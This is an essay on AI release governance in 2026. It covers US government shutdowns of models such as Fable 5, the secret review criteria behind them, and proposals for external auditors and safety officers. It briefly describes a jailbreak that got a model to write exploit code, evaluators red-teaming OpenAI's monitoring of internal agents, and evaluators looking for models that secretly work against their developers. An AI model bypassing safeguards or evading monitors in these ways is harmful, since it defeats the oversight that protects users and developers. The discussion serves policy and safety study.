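Outsiders could argue over GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra because OpenAI had published its thresholds, although some were vague. Three times in 2026, the US government stopped or limited access to new AI models without publishing any criteria. It had serious reasons to worry about what these models could do, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could look up what the officials required.

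### From an objection to an executive order

Anthropic announced its model Mythos in early April. Because Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company gave it only to selected organisations, so they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic then planned to add about 70 more, bringing the total to about 120, and the White House objected. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026) relayed the report on April 30. An anonymous official cited worries about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

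As reported, the White House expressed disagreement but did not give an order, so Anthropic had no decision to appeal. It also had no published policy to check beforehand. It did learn the general reasons, which were security and a shortage of computing capacity. Security is an obvious concern with a model like Mythos, but a shortage of computing capacity has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. An official who can object on any ground can combine safety concerns with unrelated ones.

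On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered model. Officials had until August 1 to work out the details, so a company that finished Heron in June could not have known whether the model would be covered.

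The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, but this gives developers limited protection. The disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves whatever powers federal agencies have under other laws, and a third prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for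 some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that the government often sends such letters about chip sales to China and doesn't publish them, but that none had been as broad as this one. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined its legal basis. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses it feared.

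It is also doubtful that someone who reads Fable's answer to a question has received an export, because the user never gets the model's weights or code. The department explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on Fable's answers, so access gives away part of the technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible, partly because some of Fable's answers might themselves be controlled information. But he noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. The bill suggests that not everyone thought the law already covered such access.

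Anthropic could not have learned from any published rule that it needed a licence, though it may have been warned privately. David Sacks, who formerly ran White House AI policy, said officials had first asked the company to repair a flaw in Fable or withdraw it, and Anthropic had refused. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon", but Anthropic thought it minor. The letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the company had to infer what the government wanted it to fix.

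Anthropic's later tests suggest that this was a false block. The jailbreak had led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has published no evidence against it.

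Anthropic also had little chance of a normal appeal. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the U.S. Code exempts export controls from most of it, including the sections on court review. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991) recommended repealing an earlier version of this exemption, provided that court review protected national security, but Congress included the exemption in the current export law in 2018. Other kinds of lawsuit remained possible, and the company Legion Legaltech filed one on June 23.

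Anthropic negotiated instead, and trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Nobody has said publicly whether the new filter was a condition of approval, or whether a weaker one would have been enough.

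### Permission without a licensing law

OpenAI faced a milder form of the same power. On June 26 it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, who called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

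A request needs no legal basis, and OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal. It was formally free to refuse, but two weeks earlier Anthropic had, according to Sacks, refused a request about Fable, and had then lost the use of its two newest models. OpenAI also could not have learned of the requirement from the executive order, because officials had not yet designed the voluntary review.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, argued when the president signed the order that it really created an involuntary approval system. On the day of the limited launch, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes licensing but considers this informal version worse. A drug regulator has to decide on technical grounds, and Cato thinks a system set up by Congress would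 give public reasons and allow appeals. The Center for American Progress, on the left, largely agrees. It also warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in, although it offers no evidence that either has happened.

Cato is right about reasons and appeals, but a formal agency may not have done less harm overall, since OpenAI got approval after 12 days and drug approvals take far longer. The main drawback of the informal system is uncertainty. On June 26 OpenAI could not tell its customers whether they would wait a week or six months, and Fable's users had no warning.

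The voluntary framework could have reduced this uncertainty. A White House official confirmed in early August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework exempts open-source models and restricts a developer's own employees from using a model during the 30-day review, according to details leaked to Axios and relayed in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026).

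The White House framework was unpublished, like the laws of Fuller's King Rex, but some of the companies subject to it had seen it. On September 9 a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observed that secrecy favours the large companies that have already seen the framework, while officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers and who may read it.

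### The case for the government

The government's defenders can cite the need for secrecy and speed, and the novelty of the danger. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the review is mainly meant to give the government a head start on what is coming. That could help it carry out cyberattacks and defend against them, so it has good reason to keep what it learns private. The article also doubts that the White House is hiding a mature standard, because nobody has one yet. It compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents and research to make safe.

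Commerce's letter took effect within hours, whereas an ordinary regulation requires public notice and comment. Speed matters because officials did not know at first what abilities the jailbreak could unlock. If it had given anyone with an account access to Mythos-level abilities, a delay of even a few days could have been very harmful.

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the argument that export law has always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of technology it exists to govern. Congress knew it could not list every future danger. The 2018 export law therefore told the president to set up a process for controlling emerging technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

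The government's critics accept much of this. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The dispute is therefore largely about how the government should use such a power. The arguments for acting quickly and secretly do not justify everything it did.

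The need for speed is a reason to stop a model before explaining why, but officials could have explained within days. Secrecy is a reason to keep the details of a jailbreak from the public, but a poor reason to keep them from Anthropic, which had to fix it. The novelty of the danger excuses the lack of a rule for the first case much better than for the next one. By early July officials had dealt with Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, and they could have published a page on what had worried them and what had changed their minds. If Semafor is right that they had no settled standard, they could have called the page provisional.

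A published standard would also have helped the officials defend themselves. The Pentagon had been trying since February to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting this in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Fable. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. None of this proves that the department was punishing Anthropic, but an honest official acting under secret criteria has no good way to show that she would have treated OpenAI the same.

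### Public thresholds and secret tests

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy proposes a middle course. She accepts that governments may review powerful models before release and may keep their test methods classified, but notes that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer performance. A company could look up whether its encryption product needed a licence without learning how the NSA would try to break it.

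A threshold on the amount of computation used in training should work well for deciding which models to review. Developers can calculate the figure before training begins. An earlier federal rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU sets it at 10²⁵. De Mooy warns that training computation is only a rough screen, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation and cheap further training can add dangerous abilities. She would combine it with tests of what a model can do.

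But a company can know the threshold for review without knowing how to pass. Anthropic had been working with the government on its approach since April, so it is very unlikely to have been surprised by officials' interest in Fable. It did not know, though, how serious a jailbreak had to be before they would shut the model down.

Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to score jailbreaks on how much they add to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique was narrow and added nothing to what other models could do, so it would score low on the first two. The government could publish a scale like this, along with the score at which it would act, without revealing any jailbreaks.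 A published threshold might show attackers what officials fear most, but that risk seems small if the description is general. OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber ability has been public since April 2025.

The companies' scale has two problems. They wrote it themselves, and its first criterion is another form of marginal risk, so a new jailbreak will look less serious whenever rivals' models are already easy to misuse. A threshold is also hard to enforce against the people who apply it if only they can see the test. A developer told that Heron scored seven, when the limit is six, has to trust the score. De Mooy would therefore give the developer a written explanation, with narrow deletions for security, and an appeal to a different government authority.

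She also wants reviews to end in release unless the government invokes a specific legal power to continue them. This would have given OpenAI a date to plan around. But reviewers could run out of time on the most complicated model, which may also be the most dangerous. This risk seems acceptable for the government, because it can still issue an emergency order. A safety officer usually has no such backup power, so releasing Heron automatically at a deadline would be much riskier.

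### Company officers and private auditors

By the autumn the White House was leaving more of the judgement to the companies. On September 29 Trump and executives of six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to police themselves," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

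The accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company settles the standards she is supposed to check. At first she might have almost as much discretion as the Commerce Department had over Fable, though without its power to compel anyone.

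The most useful lesson she and the safety officer could learn from the department's mistakes is to state what would end a block. If the officer stops Heron because of a jailbreak, the engineers need to know which behaviour worries her and how rare it has to become. The officer should also run the same test on the company's older models. If they fail too, she may have a reason to restrict them all, or the flaw may be less serious than she thought.

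The GPT-5.6 case shows that a request from someone with the power to block a launch can delay it as surely as an order. A company that wants to know how its safety officer uses her discretion should therefore record her requests as well as her vetoes. OpenAI should likewise record the informal delays its board committee has caused.

The officer also needs powers milder than a veto. The Commerce Department wanted to deal with one jailbreak, but it used a tool designed for exports and shut down a product worldwide. If Heron's officer can only veto, she may block a release over a problem that a filter could fix, or let the problem pass because a veto seems excessive.

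The government's best excuse for not explaining its decisions was national security. That excuse is weaker for a safety officer, who can usually explain a danger to the engineers who built the model, since they work for the same company and already have access to the model. An auditor with several clients has a better excuse than the officer, because a jailbreak she found in one company's model might also work on another's. She still has no reason to hide the jailbreak from the company whose model she is blocking.

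The government differs from safety officers and auditors mainly in how much power it has over the company. Anthropic had to obey Commerce and could not choose another department. A chief executive who dislikes his safety officer's decision may be able to replace her, and a company can usually find another auditor unless the law limits its choice. Strict demands for published criteria and detailed proof would have restrained a very powerful government, but they could leave an already weak officer unable to act, because her chief executive could dismiss any warning she had not yet fully documented. A temporary hold, like the two-week one suggested earlier for dangers outside the rules, would give her time to produce the evidence.

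## External auditors: opinion, certificate or veto

Under the White House accord of September 2026, an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, she reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that any problems are fixed. If she thinks Heron is unsafe and the board disagrees, the board's decision presumably stands.

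The auditor would have more power if a law made her approval a condition of release, or if she reported to a regulator that could block Heron's release. Whether she should have that power depends partly on how much an auditor can reliably know about a model, which is still far less than an accountant can know about a company's books.

### What financial auditors decide

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accountant checks them against published standards. She gives one of four opinions. An unqualified, or clean, opinion means the accounts are fair in every important respect. A qualified opinion means they are fair apart from a problem she describes. She gives an adverse opinion if errors make the accounts as a whole misleading, and a disclaimer if she could not get enough evidence to judge.

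Accountants call a mistake material if it would probably change a decision by someone relying on the accounts. Many start with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit. At a company that earned $200 million before tax, they would want a $15 million error corrected but might leave a $50,000 error uncorrected. A much smaller error is still material if it hides a bribe or turns a loss into a profit.

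An auditor does not close a company, however bad its accounts are, but others react to her opinion. A bank may call in a loan, shareholders may sell, and the US securities regulator generally refuses a publicly traded company's accounts if her opinion is adverse. Her opinion is therefore only advice to shareholders, but the regulator treats it like a certificate.

An AI auditor could use the disclaimer now. If she had two weeks with Heron and never saw its training records, she should be able to say that she cannot judge it, without implying that it is either dangerous or safe. Materiality is much harder to borrow from accounting. Accountants measure errors in money, but there is no agreed way to compare a jailbreak that works once in 500 attempts with a week of missing logs. Whoever decides which of these is material strongly influences whether Heron launches. If the rules leave that decision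 to the auditor, she has a lot of discretion, even if she can only publish an opinion.

### Three ways to use an auditor's finding

Suppose the auditor has examined Heron and thinks its biology safeguards are too weak.

If the auditor can only publish an opinion, the company first gives her its own assessment of Heron and access to the model and some of the staff. She judges whether the evidence supports the company's claims, mainly by the standards in the company's own safety framework. The company corrects factual errors in her draft, she publishes, and the chief executive decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, publish a reply or launch anyway. Her influence comes from the customers, journalists, insurers and employees who read the opinion, so she has little if she publishes after the launch or has to leave out her best evidence.

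A certificate depends on conditions written in advance, perhaps by a legislature or a large customer such as a government department. When the company applies, the auditor checks Heron against each condition and signs or refuses. If she refuses, the company must delay Heron while it fixes the fault, appeals or, where the rules permit, tries another auditor. She has little discretion if the company must show that it kept complete logs for 90 days, and a great deal if it must show that its safeguards are "adequate". With a condition that vague and no appeal, she can effectively veto the release. But if the company can choose among several auditors, the least demanding one in effect sets the standard.

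The auditor could instead report to a regulator. She can then pass on trade secrets and details of jailbreaks that she could not publish. Her task is to report what Heron can do, how its safeguards performed and what she could not check. The regulator applies the test in the statute, hears the company's answer and decides whether to block the release. The company can challenge that decision in court. This leaves the decision with officials who answer to elected politicians, but they need to know enough to disagree with the auditor. An agency with no AI experts of its own will tend to copy her conclusion, which gives her an unintended veto.

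Before the Fable 5 shutdown, such an auditor could have tried the disputed jailbreak on rival models and told the Commerce Department whether it added any danger. Officials would then have had better evidence than an argument between the companies.

### How much an auditor took on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for this new profession. It proposes that auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare developers' practices with their own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because even a flawless test of Heron would not show who can copy its weights. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the growth of auditing.

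The paper's main tool is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions. The levels differ mostly in what she gets to see and how much she has to take on the company's word.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. She might report that Heron's filters stopped 98% of the attacks she tried, but she would be assuming that the company gave her the version it planned to release.

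At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information than at AAL-1, relies less on the company's statements and assesses its risks as a whole. She might interview Heron's engineers, read the records of the release decision and look at how staff use the model before launch. She could then assess whether the company's safety process works, as well as whether one filter does. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

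An auditor at AAL-3 would rely on even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 she could rule out any significant deception by the company, such as showing her a tame version of Heron and keeping another for itself. Nobody can yet do an audit at either level, and the proposal calls for research and pilot projects to make such audits possible.

The levels limit overclaiming because "we found no serious problem" means different things at AAL-1 and AAL-4. A company that advertised a clean AAL-1 audit as proof of its honesty would contradict the label. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. If the company retrains Heron's filter in May, it can no longer quote the 98% from April.

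A low assurance level weakens a clean finding much more than a bad one. An auditor with limited access who gets Heron to explain how to culture a dangerous virus has found a real problem, even if the company hid other information from her. If she fails to get such an answer, Heron may still be able to give one, and she may have had too little time to find it. So an auditor at AAL-1 could often justify holding a model back, but she would have a weak basis for certifying that it is safe.

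The plan leaves auditors free to choose their methods and measures, and would rely mainly on buyers and insurers to make companies care about the results. For example, governments would require audits of the AI they purchase. The plan would also create a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one Congress set up for accountants in 2002 after the Enron scandal. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would limit her discretion without changing her opinion for her.

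### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic already has a version of the opinion design for its Risk Reports. It looks for reviewers who know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead and who have reasons to be candid. They should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Management chooses the reviewers, but it must consult the board and get the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval.

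The timing is less impressive. Anthropic gives the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, so the public may not read an objection until 37 days after the board receives the report. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report, and may later require this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) puts the usual gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a review could take up about a third of the time before the next release.

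The reviewers' view does not bind Anthropic, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer keep the final decision. The company wants outside judgements to "carry significant weight" with the public and its own employees, but it calls the practice an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. That is a fair reason not to give reviewers a veto today, though it will become less convincing as they gain experience.

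A non-binding opinion can publicly challenge a developer's evidence, as METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did. One section of the report dealt with the risk of a catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automated research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered very weak evidence because of its sample size, questions and framing. METR had already allowed for the changes that Anthropic intended to make, and METR (2026) promised a further update if the final version changed its opinion. METR published the review in May, when customers had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months.

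METR criticised Anthropic's argument, which is different from finding that the model was dangerous. Its opinion would have stopped the release if Anthropic had needed a certificate that its argument was strong, but not if METR could block only models it could show to be dangerous. The burden of proof may therefore matter more than whether the auditor's power is called a certificate or a veto.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. This check expressly excludes "substantive outcomes". The policy gives no reason, but procedure is much easier to audit. A reviewer with no knowledge of biology can establish whether the Risk Report came out on time and whether the board received it. If she also judged whether the risks were acceptable, she would be redoing the work of the expert reviewers and the executives. So Anthropic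 could pass the check even if METR had rejected the central argument of its Risk Report.

Auditing a company's procedures is still worthwhile. Gomez and colleagues found that most outside assurance at AI companies concerned particular abilities and safeguards, with little evidence that it covered governance or compliance with safety frameworks. They also argue that findings about who can escalate a concern or stop a release last much longer than findings about a model, which go out of date quickly as attackers find new tricks. An annual check makes sense for these procedures but would be nearly useless for Heron's filters.

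### Employee-like access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with ongoing access similar to an employee's. He wanted them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. The same day, Sam Altman wrote that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same" (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026).

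Neither promise gave the evaluators power to stop a release. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors belong to a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices. An embedded evaluator who objects to something at Anthropic can report it and try to persuade people. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that at most AI laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

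Anthropic moved first, announcing in mid-October that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

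Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Reuters describes three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in that tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Evaluators in this position know much more than an ordinary critic, but they have less power because they can't publish without permission.

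METR's first large assessment after gaining this access examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and indicate where they rested on redacted evidence. The redactions exposed a difficulty with the whole arrangement, because readers have to trust both METR's evidence and its judgment of how much risk is too much. Readers of a financial audit don't see the accountant's working papers either, but they can read the standard the accountant applied.

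OpenAI took longer and offered less, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for success. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

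In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements clearly fell short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, can talk only to certain people and are not checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose a refusal to confirm. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also regard the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access weeks after Altman had promised them far more.

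Narrow access can still be productive. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI could also widen the agreements after this first phase. It already intends to give Transluce more access in early 2027, including information on how test results affect releases.

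However, access would not have been enough in the Hugging Face incident. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have understood the agents' strange traffic sooner than the staff did, but she would still have had to persuade the people who had decided that the test could continue.

### Proposals to make audits compulsory

Amodei wants the law to go further than his company's voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 he proposed compulsory technical testing of advanced models, based on the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for aircraft. Under the accompanying plan in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, each developer would engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. Amodei would give the government the power to block releases, so the evaluator would only inform the decision.

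David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues (Fortune, 2026). The magazine replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. A better objection is that regulators can usually examine aircraft and medicines before anyone relies on them, whereas an AI company may use Heron for months before applying to release it. Aviation has also had trouble keeping its checks independent. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

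OpenAI published its proposal for regulation eight days before Anthropic did. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, observed that OpenAI's proposal covers in detail how federal law would displace state law but is much vaguer about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessments. The rest of the plan depends on these details. If Congress passed such a law, auditors would have to invent most of the standard while applying it.

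*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal bill, also provides for independent audits. Any such law has to specify what happens after a bad result. Otherwise a company could comply by commissioning an audit and still release its model on schedule after a terrible report.

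California has been more cautious. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to implement SB 53, defends the state's decision to let companies design their own safeguards while public bodies check their claims. Because governments that regulate too early may entrench bad rules and those that wait may act too late, the report argues that the law should generate evidence for better rules later. It also recognises that California needs more people qualified to check companies' claims, and that many governments will want assurance that models are properly tested before release. Gathering evidence first seems right if the dangers grow slowly, but if they grow as fast as Amodei fears, the state may still be gathering it when it needs to stop something.

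### Whether an auditor should have a veto

The case for a veto starts from the fact that some releases cannot be undone. A critical opinion is of little use once thousands of people have copied Heron's weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control requires someone who can stop a decision while stopping it still makes a difference, and who will answer for failing to stop it. They therefore do not count warning, auditing or publishing as control. They propose giving an outside supervisor this power, first by contract and later by law. For now, they ask companies only to publish who can stop which decisions.

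A veto would also help an auditor get information. OpenAI's evaluators had to bargain for access because the company lost little by refusing. If Heron could not launch without the auditor's agreement, it would have a strong reason to show her its training records. Its engineers would start preparing for her questions long before launch week, and she might rarely have to use the veto.

The most serious objection to an auditor's veto is that the standards are immature. METR and Anthropic's researchers looked at much of the same evidence in October, and both were very uncertain how to interpret it. If a veto rested on evidence like that, Heron's release would depend largely on how cautious the auditor was. Supporters can answer that standards improve fastest when companies need to pass them, and that regulators of other dangerous technologies did not wait for a finished science. That supports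 giving the auditor a provisional standard and revising it, but a veto with no standard would not create the same pressure to improve.

Capture is the risk that an auditor comes to serve the company she checks. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found that nobody had settled who should pay for them. When factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors routinely under-reported emissions. A veto increases the risk of capture, because a company gains much more from winning over an auditor who can block a release than one who can only object. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a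 lenient auditor. A public body could also assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers.

An honest auditor may instead be too cautious. She would be publicly blamed if she approved Heron and it helped to start an epidemic, but nobody would connect her with the deaths if she blocked it and a vaccine arrived a year late. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the similar case of the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. The threat of a lawsuit would make an auditor more cautious still, and a veto would let her block a model whenever she was in doubt.

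She also has no democratic mandate. Her expertise lets her estimate how much Heron helps a would-be terrorist, but it gives her no special right to decide how much danger strangers should accept in return for faster medical research. This is a good argument against giving the auditor a veto, but not for leaving the decision to the chief executive, whom the public did not choose either. It favours having the auditor report to a regulator.

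These objections apply mainly to judgements about acceptable risk. They apply much less to a certificate covering what an auditor can check today, such as whether the company ran the tests it had promised, kept its logs and gave her the access she asked for. She should be able to block Heron's release over a failure on any of these, because the standard is clear and the company can fix the failure. If she has checked them all and still thinks the model too dangerous, she could impose a short hold and send her evidence to a regulator, which would have to decide before the hold expired. Where no regulator has the power to decide, the nearest substitute is the company's independent board committee, which could release Heron against her advice only if it published its reasons and her objection together.

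## How much discretion to grant: a model of bias, error and vetoes

A board that appoints a safety officer has to decide how much discretion to give her before it knows which models she will judge. She will know much more about each model than the board did when it wrote her rules, so tight rules waste some of her knowledge. But her goals may differ slightly from the board's, and loose rules let her act on that difference. Economists call this the delegation problem. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies its usual form, in which the rule-maker cannot tie the expert's pay to her decisions and can only choose which decisions are open to her. This fits a safety officer well, since a company that paid her for each model she cleared could not rely much on her judgment.

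In the 1970s, the economist Bengt Holmström solved a simple version of the problem, showing how the right amount of discretion depends on the officer's bias. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured how biased AI safety officers are or how often they are wrong, though field experiments have measured something similar for inspectors in other fields.

### A floor for a lenient officer

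The stringency of a model's safeguards is measured on a scale from 0, the least that any model needs, to 1, the most. The right level for a particular model is *s*, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The board writes its rules without knowing *s*, which the officer learns by examining the model. If she chooses level *x*, the loss is (*x* − *s*)². An error of 0.2 therefore causes four times the loss of an error of 0.1, and an error of a given size causes the same loss whether the safeguards are too heavy or too light. The officer is lenient and prefers *s* − *b*, where *b* is her bias.

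With full discretion she always sets the level *b* too low, so the loss is *b*². The board could instead write a fixed rule that requires the same level for every model. The best such level is 1/2, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.0833, however biased the officer is. Full discretion beats the fixed rule if *b* is below about 0.29.

The board can do better than both by setting a floor, *f*, and leaving the officer free above it. She wants to go below the floor when *s* − *b* is less than *f*, meaning the model's right level is below *f* + *b*. For all such models she picks *f*. Moving the floor slightly affects only these models, so the board should set it at the level that suits them best on average. Their right levels are spread evenly between 0 and *f* + *b*, so their average is (*f* + *b*)/2. Setting *f* equal to that average gives *f* = *b*. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting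 from Bias*, give the general form of this condition for the mirror-image problem, in which the expert wants to go too high and needs a cap.

For models whose right level is between 0 and 2*b*, the officer has to choose the floor, and adding up (*b* − *s*)² over that range gives an expected loss of 2*b*³/3. For the remaining share of models, 1 − 2*b*, the floor doesn't constrain her and she chooses a level *b* too low, which adds *b*²(1 − 2*b*). The total expected loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

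| Officer's bias | Floor at *b* | Full discretion | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |

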